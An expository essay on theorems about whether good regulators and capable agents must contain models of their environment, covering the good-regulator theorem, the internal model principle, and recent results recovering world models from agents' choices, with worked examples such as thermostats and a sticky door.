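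The theorem also doesn't distinguish a stored belief from a stored plan. In the two-price example, the note after report C could just as well be "buy at 50 cents only", and in the Kelly bet example it could be "stake 20%". These notes correspond one to one with the posteriors, so they satisfy the theorem. Wentworth introduced Y partly to stop the regulator from making its decision in advance and storing that. But a regulator that knows which problems might arise can prepare a decision for each one.

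The difference between a belief and a plan would matter if the trader met a new problem. A trader who remembered only the plan "Buy at 50 cents only" couldn't use it to decide whether to pay 58 cents, but one who remembered the belief "0.6" could. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it applies only to problems that the regulator was already prepared for.

### The cost of storage and the value of accuracy

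Selection that rewards only good decisions will not remove a regulator that stores more information than it needs. If prices of 50 and 65 cents are equally likely, a trader with the 1.5-bit notes earns 4.375 cents a day on average, and so does one who copies out the whole report. Selection favours the shorter notes only if it also penalises storage.

If storage is too expensive, though, selection will favour notes too short to capture the posterior. With 1-bit notes, the trader can't tell C from D. The average probability after these two reports is 0.65, so buying at 65 cents earns nothing on average, and the trader makes 3.75 cents a day. Saving half a bit therefore reduces profit before storage costs by 0.625 cents a day. If storage costs more than 1.25 cents per bit, the trader with the shorter notes earns more after paying for it. In this example, selection for profit after storage costs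 favours notes that match the posterior only if storage costs more than zero but less than 1.25 cents per bit.

The theorem avoids this trade-off by giving optimal decisions absolute priority over saving memory. Without that priority, small differences between posteriors may not be worth remembering. Forgetting does more harm when the right actions differ greatly, and Nayebi proves that some loss is unavoidable if memory merges histories that call for opposite, confident bets.

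Making a memory slightly too small can completely change what it should store, rather than just make it less precise. One of paulom's examples works as a card game. A player sees a card from a pack with three suits and four ranks, stores one of a limited number of labels, and later guesses either the suit for $4 or the rank for $5. With four labels, the player should store the rank and win $5 every time. With three, storing the rank would work for only three quarters of the cards and win $3.75 on average, so the player should store the suit and win $4 every time. The suit gives no information about the rank, so the three-label memory keeps none of the information in the four-label one.

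Another of these examples, with costs added, shows how selection could fail to build up a memory one step at a time. The pack now has two suits and three ranks. A correct suit pays $8, a correct rank pays $21, a wrong guess costs $1,000, and the player may decline to guess. The best average winnings are $0 with one label, $8 with two and $21 with three. If each label after the first costs $9, the net results are $0, −$1 and $3. Three labels are best, but a process that added one label at a time and kept only improvements would stay at one.

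*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) describes experiments with recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one step to the next as a kind of memory. The networks learned to estimate the future reward from each action in several problems where they couldn't see the full state. During training, the mutual information between the hidden state and the correct posterior rose for the parts of the environment that mattered to the best decisions and fell for the parts that didn't. Networks whose hidden states held more information about the posterior also performed better. Wentworth's theorem would lead us to expect this pattern, although the networks weren't exactly optimal and the measurements don't show that they stored only the minimum.

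### Finding the memory in a real system

The theorem assumes a diagram in which all the regulator's information about X must pass through M. It doesn't show that an optimal regulator will contain such a bottleneck. A trader who can keep the morning's report on the desk until evening doesn't need notes. Even with the bottleneck, the theorem doesn't specify how the regulator turns its memory and the later input into an action, so a look-up table would be enough for that step.

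Readers of Wentworth's post applied the theorem to neural networks. In their version, X is the training data, M is the network's trained weights, and Y is a new input, such as an image to classify. Training on sufficiently varied tasks should then leave a model of the world in the weights. Wentworth agreed with the outline and expected the theorem to fit most architectures in use, but he warned that someone would have to identify the system, memory, inputs and outcome separately for each kind of network. The theorem's conditions also may not hold, because a network may have far more weights than it needs, and then nothing forces it to store only the minimum.

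One reader proposed using the theorem to look for an agent's memory by searching its internal state for whatever it carries from an earlier time to a later one, and treating that as the candidate for M. This would be easier in a recurrent network, whose design restricts what passes from one step to the next, than in an organism that can store information throughout its body and surroundings. Wentworth described the theorem as a side project. He was more interested in when a regulator's model reflects the internal structure of the system it controls, not just the system's outward behaviour.

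## Regulators that act over time, and the charge of triviality

A room thermostat controls temperature without any obvious model of what it controls. It turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. It doesn't measure the weather or predict when the sun will come out. The 1970 theorem doesn't even cover this device, because the theorem's regulator acts once, without observing the outcome, whereas a thermostat acts repeatedly and responds only to the outcome.

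Richard Kennaway argued in the discussion of *Without models*, a forum post about control systems, that the thermostat's designer needs a model but the thermostat doesn't. You could call the bend of its metal strip a model of the temperature, but a thermometer contains the same kind of strip and controls nothing. The switching rule explains the control, and it doesn't correspond to anything outside the thermostat. One reader proposed a looser definition, under which a controller has a model if knowing the controller lets you describe its environment more briefly. Kennaway replied that nobody uses the word that way except to defend the claim that thermostats have models. Later theorems about regulators that act over time define "model" in several ways, and how much each theorem proves depends on its definition.

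### Cancelling a disturbance exactly

Control theory has its own version of the claim, the *internal model principle*. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham developed it in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (1975) and *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976) for linear systems, in which doubling every input doubles every output. If a controller exactly cancels every disturbance of some kind, and still does so after small changes to the equipment, it must use feedback and contain a part that can generate disturbances of that kind by itself.

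A heated room shows why. Let e be the number of degrees by which the room is above its target. In mild weather, half of any error disappears each hour. A cold spell then takes away another 2 degrees an hour, while the heater adds u degrees:

e(t + 1) = 0.5 e(t) + u(t) − 2.

A controller that responds only to the current error might set u = −0.5e. The room then settles 2 degrees below its target, because the heater works only while there is an error. A stronger response reduces the error, but a response more than three times as strong makes the temperature swing ever more widely, so no controller of this type can bring the lasting error below 1 degree.

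The controller can also store a number m, which starts at 0. Each hour it subtracts a quarter of the current error from m and sets the heater to u = m − 0.5e. While the room is too cold, m rises. If the room starts on target, the error is 2 degrees after an hour, 1 degree after four hours and about 0.04 degrees after ten. The error finally vanishes when m reaches 2, the strength of the cold spell. If the heater delivers only 90% of its rated power, m rises to 2.22 instead and the error still vanishes.

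Engineers call this *integral control* because m adds up past errors. When the error is zero, m follows the rule m(t + 1) = m(t), which can produce any constant. A steady cold spell follows the same rule. This shared rule is the "internal model", and the past errors determine the value of m.

The same controller can't exactly cancel a disturbance that rises and falls over the day. A smooth daily wave d, measured hourly, obeys

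d(t + 1) = 1.932 d(t) − d(t − 1),

so the controller needs a memory that follows this equation whenever the error is zero. Its past errors set the height and timing of the stored wave. If the two rules don't quite match, some error remains, as simulations in *Event disturbance rejection* (2025) show for a different kind of system.

According to *Regulation without calibration* (2025), integral control is the reason most industrial controllers exist, but the general demand for an exact replica of outside signals is unrealistic in practice. Biologists use the principle too. *Symmetry invariance for adapting biological systems* (2010) explains that it should be possible to rewrite any system that adapts perfectly to constant signals as one with integral feedback. The rewriting may be needed because the integrator doesn't have to be a separate, recognisable part.

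An ordinary on/off thermostat has no integrator, and the principle doesn't require it to have one. Ruffini points out that the temperature keeps cycling within a band, so the thermostat never achieves the exact regulation that the principle assumes.

### What the principle assumes

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, restated the result without linear equations, using only sets and functions. The environment follows its own fixed rule and drives the *plant*, the thing under control, such as the room. The controller affects the plant and receives information from it. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, separate this version into four assumptions:

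1. The environment, plant and controller interact in this way, and the environment is unaffected by the other two.
2. From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches its target states and stays there.
3. While the system is on target, the controller's next state depends only on its current state.
4. In the long run, each state of the environment occurs together with exactly one state of the whole system.

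Baltieri and colleagues derive from the first three assumptions that the controller models the whole system, including itself. "Model" here means a simplified copy, in which each state of the whole system corresponds to one state of the controller and the correspondence still holds after both move forward a step. The fourth assumption turns this into a model of the environment alone. Wonham adds a condition called *detectability*, under which the environment's state can be determined from the controller's states over time. The copy is then faithful, meaning that different environment states correspond to different controller states.

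The third assumption comes from feedback, where a controller that responds only to errors receives no signal when there are none. Baltieri and colleagues point out that this assumption excludes many ordinary controllers, such as one that has to keep correcting for noise to stay within a margin. It also excludes the on/off thermostat, which responds to the temperature even while the room stays within its band. Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth assumption hard to motivate in practice.

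A reader of Alfred Harwood's introduction to the abstract version, *The internal model principle*, asked whether the theorem simply assumes its conclusion. Harwood replied "That sounds about right", and added that the interesting claim is that real controllers satisfy the assumptions when they work as intended. The linear version is more informative because it rules out controllers that someone might otherwise try.

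Baltieri and colleagues also connect this kind of model to Bayesian reasoning by interpreting each controller state as a belief that the system is in one of the states corresponding to it. These beliefs are *possibilistic*, meaning they list what could be the case without assigning probabilities. As the controller changes state, its beliefs change consistently with the system's dynamics. In the heated room, once the error is zero, m = 2 amounts to a belief that the cold takes away 2 degrees an hour.

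This is a very limited form of Bayesian reasoning, because observations make no difference. The beliefs of a controller that cancels the daily wave change from hour to hour, but only on a fixed schedule. The beliefs attached to different controller states also never overlap. Describing a reasoner that learns from evidence requires a less restrictive definition.

### Agents and environments as coupled machines

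Virgo and colleagues, the same four researchers, provide one. Their agent is a machine with a set of internal states X, and its environment is another machine with a set of states Y. At each step, the agent in state x takes the action r(x). The environment's rule e(y, a) takes its current state y and the agent's action a, and produces a new state y′ and a sensor reading s. The agent receives s and moves to state u(x, s). Nothing is random, and the agent need not see everything in its environment.

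An observer chooses a *good set* G of pairs (x, y), where x is the agent's state and y is the environment's state. For a thermostat, G might contain every pair in which the room is between 18°C and 21°C. For an animal, G might depend on the animal's own state, such as its body temperature.

A *regulating set* R is a non-empty part of G that the coupled machines never leave once they are in it. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists. This definition requires success only from suitable starting points, since even a good thermostat can't stop a room from being too cold if it starts out freezing.

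The beliefs come directly from R. When the agent is in state x, the observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

This *belief map* is consistent if the beliefs change as a reasoner's should. An agent may believe that the environment is in one of the states in B, take action a and receive reading s. If these beliefs are correct, the environment is now in a state y′ for which e(y, a) = (y′, s) for some y in B. The agent's new beliefs must include all such states, but may include others, because Virgo and colleagues allow a reasoner to forget.

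The observer also attributes goals to the agent, using a *normative map* φ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in G}, which gives the environment states that are acceptable when the agent is in state x. Virgo and colleagues call the agent a *subjective good regulator* if its beliefs are consistent, it always believes that its goal is satisfied, and in at least one state it believes that something is possible.

Their Theorem 3.4 states that an agent is a good regulator, with good set G and regulating set R, exactly when it is a subjective good regulator with these beliefs and goals. The proof matches the conditions in the two definitions. If (x, y) is in R, then y is possible according to the agent's beliefs. Because the machines never leave R, the next environment state is possible according to the agent's next beliefs, as consistency requires. The converse follows by the same argument. R lies inside G exactly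 when every believed state is acceptable, and R is non-empty exactly when the agent has a non-empty belief in some state.

### The beliefs of a thermostat

An invented thermostat illustrates what the theorem attributes to a regulator. The thermostat has two states, On and Off. At each step, the room warms by 1°C if the heater is on and cools by 1°C if it is off. The sensor then reads "low" at 18°C or below, "high" at 21°C or above, and "middle" otherwise. A low reading switches the thermostat to On, a high reading switches it to Off, and a middle reading leaves its state unchanged.

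Suppose temperatures from 18°C to 21°C are good. Starting at 18°C with the heater on, the room warms to 21°C. The thermostat then switches the heater off, the room cools to 18°C and the cycle repeats. The regulating set therefore contains 18, 19 and 20 with the heater on, and 21, 20 and 19 with it off. The table compares the attributed beliefs with those of a reasoner who forgets nothing.

| State and attributed belief | Next reading | What the reasoner could conclude | Next state and attributed belief |
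|---|---|---|---|
| On: 18, 19 or 20 | middle | 19 or 20 | On: 18, 19 or 20 |
| On: 18, 19 or 20 | high | 21 | Off: 19, 20 or 21 |
| Off: 19, 20 or 21 | middle | 19 or 20 | Off: 19, 20 or 21 |
| Off: 19, 20 or 21 | low | 18 | On: 18, 19 or 20 |

Every entry in the last column includes the temperatures in the third column, so the beliefs are consistent. They are also vague. After a high reading the room must be at 21°C, but a device with only two states can't keep that information. These beliefs overlap and depend on observations, unlike those in the internal model principle.

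The beliefs also depend on the observer. If temperatures from 17°C to 22°C are acceptable, the original regulating set still works, but so does a larger one in which the heater can be on anywhere from 17°C to 21°C and off anywhere from 18°C to 22°C. An observer who chooses the larger set will attribute vaguer beliefs to the same thermostat. Virgo and colleagues accept this, arguing that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real but that the observer chooses the interpretation.

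The theorem does exclude some machines. If an installer connects the sensor backwards, so that a low reading turns the heater off, the room always ends up outside the good range. Therefore no regulating set exists, and no observer can find beliefs that satisfy the definition. We could still interpret the device as believing the room might be at any temperature, but then it wouldn't believe its goal was satisfied.

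### Regulation as compression

Requiring exact regulation or a sharp boundary between good and bad states suits some controllers better than others. Ruffini's *The Algorithmic Regulator* instead measures how much simpler a regulator makes the world's output. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a million random digits have no description much shorter than themselves.

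Ruffini treats the world W and the regulator R as deterministic programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps. The regulator is good if the output is simpler with the regulator on than off:

Δ = K(output with R off) − K(output with R on) > 0.

The regulator contains a model of the world if knowing its program, R, shortens the description of the world's program, W. Describing the two programs together instead of separately saves M = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R) bits. This definition is close to the one Kennaway rejected.

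The main theorem needs a prior probability for each program, and Ruffini uses one that halves with every extra bit of length. After observing the output x with the regulator on, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator satisfies

P(W, R | x) ≤ C × 2^(M − Δ),

where C is a constant. The proof starts from the fact that the probability of a pair falls by half with every extra bit in its joint description. A world that produces a complicated output on its own can't have a very short program. If the output becomes simple once the regulator is on, the pair is therefore much longer than the output requires, unless the two programs share information.

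Ruffini concludes that little shared information becomes exponentially unlikely as the gap Δ grows, but this conclusion needs careful reading. Suppose the greenhouse's temperature record takes 1,000 bits to describe without shutters and 20 bits when the gardener closes insulated shutters every day, a gap of 980 bits. A rule such as "always close the shutters" might take 10 bits, so it can't share much more than 10 bits with the weather. The theorem then gives this pair a probability of at most about C × 2^(−970).

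The bound is correct, but it doesn't show that the gardener must know more about the weather. The pair is improbable mainly because complicated weather is improbable under this prior. Once we know the weather is complicated, that penalty applies to every candidate, and a gardener with a 10-bit rule is still a good explanation. A large gap therefore doesn't show that a regulator contains much information about the world.

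Ruffini's conclusion also differs from the internal model principle in that it is probabilistic, doesn't assume linear equations or perfect control, and doesn't require a copy of the disturbance's dynamics. By Ruffini's account, an on/off thermostat has a very compressed model of the room, since its rule reflects, for example, that heating raises the temperature. Kennaway would attribute that knowledge to the designer. Since no program can calculate K exactly, Ruffini suggests estimating Δ with file compressors.

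### A spring, a rock and a doorstop

Thobani argued in 2024 that the 1970 theorem and the internal model principle can't show that agents need internal models, because the definitions of "model" in both also fit things that plainly have no internal model. Thobani concentrated on the internal model principle because it sets a higher standard than the 1970 theorem.

One counterexample is a bicycle with front suspension on ground that gradually levels out. The ground is the environment, the frame is the plant and the suspension spring is the controller. Regulation is perfect when the frame is level. The height of the ground determines the length of the spring, and different heights give different lengths, so the spring's changes mirror those of the ground. The spring meets the principle's conditions, but nobody could use it to predict the ground ahead, because its information comes from the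 ground pressing on it at that moment.

A defender might reply that the environment must not affect the controller while the system is on target. Thobani answers with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate every hour. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach, out of reach. If it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. The rock's radioactivity serves as a clock. From then on, a rock on the beach at an even hour or on the seabed at an odd hour corresponds to a high wave, and the other combinations to a low wave. Grouped this way, the rock's states match the waves forever without further contact.

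Thobani objected that the rock does nothing with this correspondence, and doubted that a person could use it either, since identifying the groups might take an infinitely long list of clock readings. The second point is weak for this example because, as Harwood's *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* points out, someone who can read the clock only needs to check whether the hour is even or odd. The first objection remains. Harwood adds the example of two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. Each is a model of the other by the principle's definition, but hitting one with a hammer doesn't affect the other.

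Thobani holds that a genuine model makes predictions about its target, which an agent uses to guide its actions. The model may also need some ability to run without constant input. The controller with the stored number m meets this standard much better than the rock does. Its stored value drives the heater, and if the thermometer stuck at zero error, the controller would keep supplying the heat the cold spell requires. The counterexamples therefore show that the general definition is too broad, but not that the integrators and oscillators in real controllers are models only in name.

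Virgo and colleagues' definition is broader still, and they provide their own counterexample, a doorstop. It has one state, no sensors and no choice of action, but it keeps the door open. By their theorem, an observer can attribute to it the unchanging belief that the environment is in the regulating set. They call such a model trivial and see no need to take it seriously. A detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects is at the other extreme, because the attributed beliefs would follow what the detective learns. The invented thermostat is only slightly less trivial than the doorstop, since it has two beliefs that differ by one temperature at each end.

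Virgo and colleagues conclude that any theorem giving every good regulator a model has to allow for trivial ones. This accepts Thobani's point about permissive definitions and keeps the theorem, but it makes "has a model" nearly uninformative until someone can measure how trivial a model is. They expect such a measure to involve how closely the agent and its environment are intertwined, but they don't yet offer one. They also disagree with Thobani about whose interpretation counts. Thobani requires that someone, either the agent or a person, use the model, while Virgo and colleagues require only that an observer could interpret the agent as having one.

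### What remains of the necessity claim

The original linear result holds up best, and an example shows what selection would need to do to enforce it. Suppose a manufacturer tests controllers for the heated room in cold spells of different strengths, using heaters of slightly different power, and discards any that leave a lasting error. A controller preset to add 2 degrees an hour passes at only one strength. A controller that measures the cold outdoors and supplies matching heat needs no stored value, but if its heater delivers 10% too little, the room stays 0.4 degrees too cold in a 2-degree cold spell. Controllers with an integrator pass every test.

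If the manufacturer accepts anything between 18°C and 21°C, however, an on/off thermostat can pass too. Real selection nearly always has some tolerance, and Harwood notes that even in working control systems the error usually becomes small without reaching zero. For regulation within a margin, Kennaway's claim that a controller need not contain a model, in the ordinary sense, still stands. Virgo and colleagues' theorem covers such regulators, but it is an equivalence, so the property it identifies adds nothing for selection to favour beyond successful regulation.

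Harwood objects mainly that the internal model principle, as a selection theorem, applies only once the system is in a good state. An agent that improves its situation should also have a model of the bad states it starts from. The embodied-agent theorem has a similar gap, since the beliefs it attributes never include a bad state. If the invented thermostat is switched on in a room at 10°C, it heats the room to 18°C and then keeps it in the good range. While the room warms up, the observer has to attribute to the thermostat the false belief that the temperature is already 18, 19 or 20 degrees.

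## From good performance to a world model

Most of the theorems about regulators assume that the regulator is optimal. Conant and Ashby's regulator achieves the lowest possible entropy, and the gooder regulator maximises expected utility exactly. Evolution, markets and training rarely produce optimal agents, but they do keep agents that perform well. Several later results instead assume a given level of performance and derive what an agent needs to reach it.

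### What a controller has to observe

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, asked how much a controller must know about a system to make it more predictable. The system starts in an uncertain state X, the controller takes an action C, and the system ends in state X′. A blind controller chooses its action without any information about X, like a timer that turns on a lawn sprinkler. For any controller,

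H(X) − H(X′) ≤ D + I(X; C).

The left side is the entropy the controller removes. D is the most entropy a blind controller could remove with the same actions, from any starting distribution. I(X; C) is the mutual information between state and action, or how much the action reveals about the state. Each bit of entropy the controller removes beyond D therefore requires at least one bit of mutual information.

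Suppose a switch is equally likely to be up or down, and the controller can only flip it or leave it alone. A blind controller can't make the switch's position any more predictable, so D is 0. A controller that sees the switch and flips it whenever it is down removes the full 1 bit of entropy. Its action reveals where the switch was, so the mutual information is also 1 bit. If the controller misreads the switch 10% of the time, the switch ends up down 10% of the time, which leaves an entropy of 0.469 bits. The controller has removed 0.531 bits, and the mutual information is also 0.531 bits.

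Touchette and Lloyd (2004) gave a short proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. On the occasions when the controller takes a particular action, it does what a blind controller could do starting from the distribution of states that lead to that action. It therefore removes at most D from the uncertainty that remains once we know the action, so H(X′ | C) ≥ H(X | C) − D. Forgetting the action can't reduce our uncertainty about the outcome, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′ | C), and therefore H(X′) ≥ H(X | C) − D. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the result, because H(X) − H(X | C) is the mutual information.

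This theorem doesn't require the controller to be optimal or simple, and a constant action doesn't count as a model under it. The gardener who closes insulated shutters every day removes a lot of entropy, but a blind controller with the same shutters could remove just as much, so the theorem doesn't require the gardener to have any information. Chaotic systems are the opposite case. If every available action adds at least λ bits of uncertainty about the state at each step, that uncertainty keeps growing under a blind controller, and holding the state within a fixed range takes at least λ bits of measurement per step.

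However, D can be larger than the reduction a blind controller could achieve from the actual starting distribution, because it covers every starting distribution. Suppose a dial is equally likely to be at any of eight positions, numbered 0 to 7. The controller names a position, and the dial jumps to 0 if it was at that position and otherwise stays put. A blind controller can reduce this dial's entropy by at most a quarter of a bit. But if the dial had started at either 0 or 7 with equal probability, naming 7 would have removed one bit, so D is 1. A controller could therefore remove three quarters of a bit from the eight-position dial, which no blind controller can do, and the theorem still wouldn't show that it had any information. Like the 1970 theorem, this one doesn't take into account which outcome the controller brings about.

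### Reading transition probabilities from an agent's choices

A controller can track which way a switch points without modelling what the switch does. In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, a world model usually estimates the transition probability P(s′ | s, a), the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an outsider can recover these probabilities from the choices of any agent that performs well on enough goals.

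The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. It is told its goal, which may be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the length of its longest sequence. An agent with failure rate δ has at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance of success on each goal up to depth n.

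The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes, and an outsider wants to learn this figure by watching the robot's choices. The outsider tells the robot to turn left or right, then push the door ten times. A robot that turns left succeeds if the door opens at most r times, and one that turns right succeeds if it opens more than r times.

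| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left at r = 3, the median number of openings. The outsider can conclude that the door opens on about 26% to 36% of pushes. Nothing else about the building affects the choice, because the robot can always get back to the door and has no deadline.

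Deeper goals allow more pushes and so a more precise estimate. Richens and colleagues proved that the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where P is the true probability. For the sticky door and a perfect agent, this is 0.065 at depth 101 and 0.020 at depth 1,001. An agent with a failure rate of 90% also reveals the probability to within 0.065, if it keeps to that failure rate up to depth 1,001. Even a poor agent must usually turn the right way, because with so many pushes one of the two alternatives is nearly always hopeless. Rare events are harder to recover. If the door opened on one push in a thousand, the error at depth 1,001 could be as large as 0.0014, so even a perfect agent might not reveal whether the door ever opens.

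The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. If such an agent wants to be through a door at the next step and chooses door A over door B, we learn only that A is at least as likely to open. The chances could be 90% and 50%, or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an optimal agent of this type need not put any limit on any single transition probability. Choices about repeated attempts reveal more about a probability, because the agent has to compare a count that depends on it with a threshold.

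In an experiment, agents were trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about what its choices would reveal. The transition probabilities could still be recovered from those choices with a low average error, which shrank roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggested that good average performance might be enough to recover a world model.

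### Agents that randomise or can't see the state

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments that an agent can't fully observe.

Randomising can hide what an agent knows. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between left and right, and then pushes the door as required, succeeds at least half as often as the best possible robot, but its choices reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half. The error then still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, though the constants are worse than for an agent that doesn't randomise.

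The extension to hidden states is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals refer to the real states and set no deadline. A blindfolded robot can turn left or right and then try actions at random until it has pushed the door ten times. It may succeed without knowing it. Only the first turn matters, and the robot needs to know only how often the door opens to choose it. Cifuentes notes that the result would fail if the goals referred to what the agent observes, and might fail if slow success counted for less.

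Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. The goal "at most three openings in ten pushes" is a choice among 176 sequences of openings and failures. Cifuentes's goals offer only two sequences, such as the door opening r times in a row or staying shut ten times in a row. With the sticky door, ten failures in a row have a probability of 0.7¹⁰ = 0.0282. Two openings in a row are more likely, at 0.09, but three are slightly less likely, at 0.027. A perfect agent therefore switches from pursuing the openings at r = 2 to pursuing the failures at r = 3, which shows that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.245 and 0.302. For agents that don't randomise, the error from such goals shrinks as log n / n, faster than 1/√n.

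### The betting lemma

Nayebi requires good performance only on average over a set of goals. The proofs reduce each goal to a bet between two actions, L and R, with chances of success u_L and u_R. An agent that takes L with probability q succeeds with probability

V = q u_L + (1 − q) u_R.

The best possible chance of success, V*, is the larger of u_L and u_R. Nayebi measures regret as the fraction of this chance that the agent loses, δ = 1 − V/V*. Suppose L is the better action, and let w = 1 − q be the probability of taking the wrong one. Then V = u_L − w(u_L − u_R), and so

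δ = w (u_L − u_R)/u_L.

If the chances are 0.8 and 0.2, an agent that takes the wrong action with probability w has a regret of (0.6/0.8)w = 0.75w. An agent with at most 6% regret therefore takes the wrong action at most 8% of the time. At 8%, its chance of success is 0.92 × 0.8 + 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.752, which is 94% of 0.8. If the chances are 0.51 and 0.49, however, even an agent that always takes the wrong action has a regret of only 3.9%. An agent with low regret must therefore usually choose correctly when the chances are far apart, but it can guess when they are close.

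### Transition models from average regret

Nayebi applied the lemma to either-or goals like those about the sticky door, and averaged regret over every transition and every threshold r. An outsider can estimate a transition probability by adding up the agent's probabilities of betting on "more than r" over all the thresholds, subtracting one half and dividing by the number of attempts. A perfect agent bets on "more than r" at each threshold below the median, so its total equals the median.

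For the margin in the 0.8 and 0.2 example, the average error of these estimates is at most about 2/√n + δ/0.75, where n is now the number of attempts and δ is the average regret. The first term comes from thresholds near the median, where the bets are close. The second term doesn't shrink as n grows. With 10,000 attempts and 6% regret, the bound is 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10.

In a large environment, an average error of 0.10 can be worse than that of a trivial guess. With 20 states, the average transition probability is 1/20, so guessing zero for every transition would give an average error of only 0.05. An agent that knew nothing about its environment and always bet on "at most r" would have an average regret of about 5% when the number of attempts is large. It would be wrong only at thresholds below the median, which are few because most transitions are rare. An agent with 6% regret on this set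 of goals could therefore be following the same kind of constant policy that made the 1970 theorem trivial. The world-model theorem becomes informative when regret is well below that of such a policy.

For agents that can't see the whole state, Nayebi uses bets on future observations and rules out evaluations in which one answer is almost always right. Suppose an outsider asks an agent to choose between betting on an event and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. By repeating the question with K lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, the outsider can estimate the probability of the event after each history. The average squared error is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²), where δ is the agent's average regret. With ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05 if the average regret is zero and at most 0.15 if it is 1%.

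### What memory must keep apart

Nayebi's theorem about memory follows from a similar calculation. Suppose an event has an 80% chance after one history and a 20% chance after another, but the agent's memory is the same after both. The agent then has to bet on the event with the same probability q in either case. Its regret is 0.75(1 − q) after the first history and 0.75q after the second, so the average is 0.375 whatever q is. If the agent's average regret over the evaluation is 3%, it can have the same memory after two histories like these in at most 0.03/0.375 = 8% of the cases tested.

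The gooder regulator theorem also rules out such merging, but only for a regulator that makes perfect decisions. Nayebi's result requires only low regret and doesn't assume that storage is costly, so the agent may also store irrelevant information. To prove that two agents must have equivalent memories, Nayebi adds the condition that neither keeps unnecessary distinctions. Their memories are then the same up to relabelling as their regret approaches zero.

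Other corollaries apply the same argument to particular sets of tasks. Suppose a market's price today looks the same in a boom as in a slump, but the two call for opposite bets. A successful trader must then remember which one the market is in. Nayebi compares such lasting internal variables to the functional role of emotions, without claiming that they involve experience. Another corollary concerns tasks that come in separate blocks and derives what Nayebi calls "informational modularity". This means that memory must keep the distinctions each block tests, though a single memory without separate parts could keep them all.

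### Why counterfactuals stay out of reach

Even exact transition probabilities aren't generally enough to answer *counterfactual* questions, such as "What would have happened if I had pressed the other button?" The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes these from questions about *interventions*, such as "What will happen if I press this button?" Transition probabilities are enough to answer questions about what will happen when the agent's choice of action counts as an intervention.

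Nayebi's proof uses two environments that we can picture as machines, each with two buttons and a lamp. Each machine tosses a hidden coin before every press. On the first machine, the lamp lights whenever the coin lands heads, whichever button you press. On the second, button 1 lights the lamp on heads and button 2 lights it on tails. So every button lights the lamp half the time. Suppose you press button 1 and the lamp lights. If you had pressed button 2 instead, the lamp would still have lit on the first machine but not on the second.

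No bet on what the buttons will do can distinguish these machines, so an agent could make every such bet perfectly without knowing the answer. This problem doesn't arise when an action in a given state always has the same result, because the transition model then specifies what each alternative action would have done. Richens and colleagues also point out that transition probabilities don't generally reveal which of two features of the same state causes the other, so an agent can be good at new goals in a familiar environment without knowing the direction of causation.

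### How much one policy reveals

An agent that succeeds at thousands of either-or goals is unusual. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) found this class of goals unnatural and asked instead what we can learn from a policy that is optimal for a single reward function. The reward varies with the state, and the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

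For an environment with n states and m actions, the policy provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. With 10 states and 4 actions, this is 10 × 2 = 20 bits. A full description of the environment has nm(n − 1) free parameters, which is 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 transition probabilities. The policy therefore provides one bit for every 18 of these parameters.

The proof begins with an outsider who considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely. There are mⁿ possible policies, about a million in the example. For any two of them, swapping the effects of their actions in each state where they differ turns an environment where one is optimal into one where the other is. So each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Because ties have probability zero, that share is 1/mⁿ, and learning which policy is optimal gives the outsider log₂ mⁿ =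 n log₂ m bits of information.

The answer is the same for any such reward function, and for total, discounted or long-run average reward. But it depends on the outsider's initial ignorance. An outsider who already knew that action 1 was best in every state would learn nothing from seeing the policy. Harwood and colleagues extended the result to other starting beliefs that stay the same when the actions are relabelled.

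The result also applies to an agent that looks only one step ahead, if it could start in any state. This is consistent with what Richens and colleagues proved about such agents. Learning that door A is better than door B rules out half of the possible environments, but doesn't limit the probability that A will open. A policy can therefore carry information about an environment without containing an estimate of any transition probability.

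### Extracting a model, storing one and using one

Richens and colleagues concluded that any general agent must learn a world model. They were responding to a view associated with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations because the world is its own best model. Whether their theorem refutes Brooks depends on what it means for an agent to have a model.

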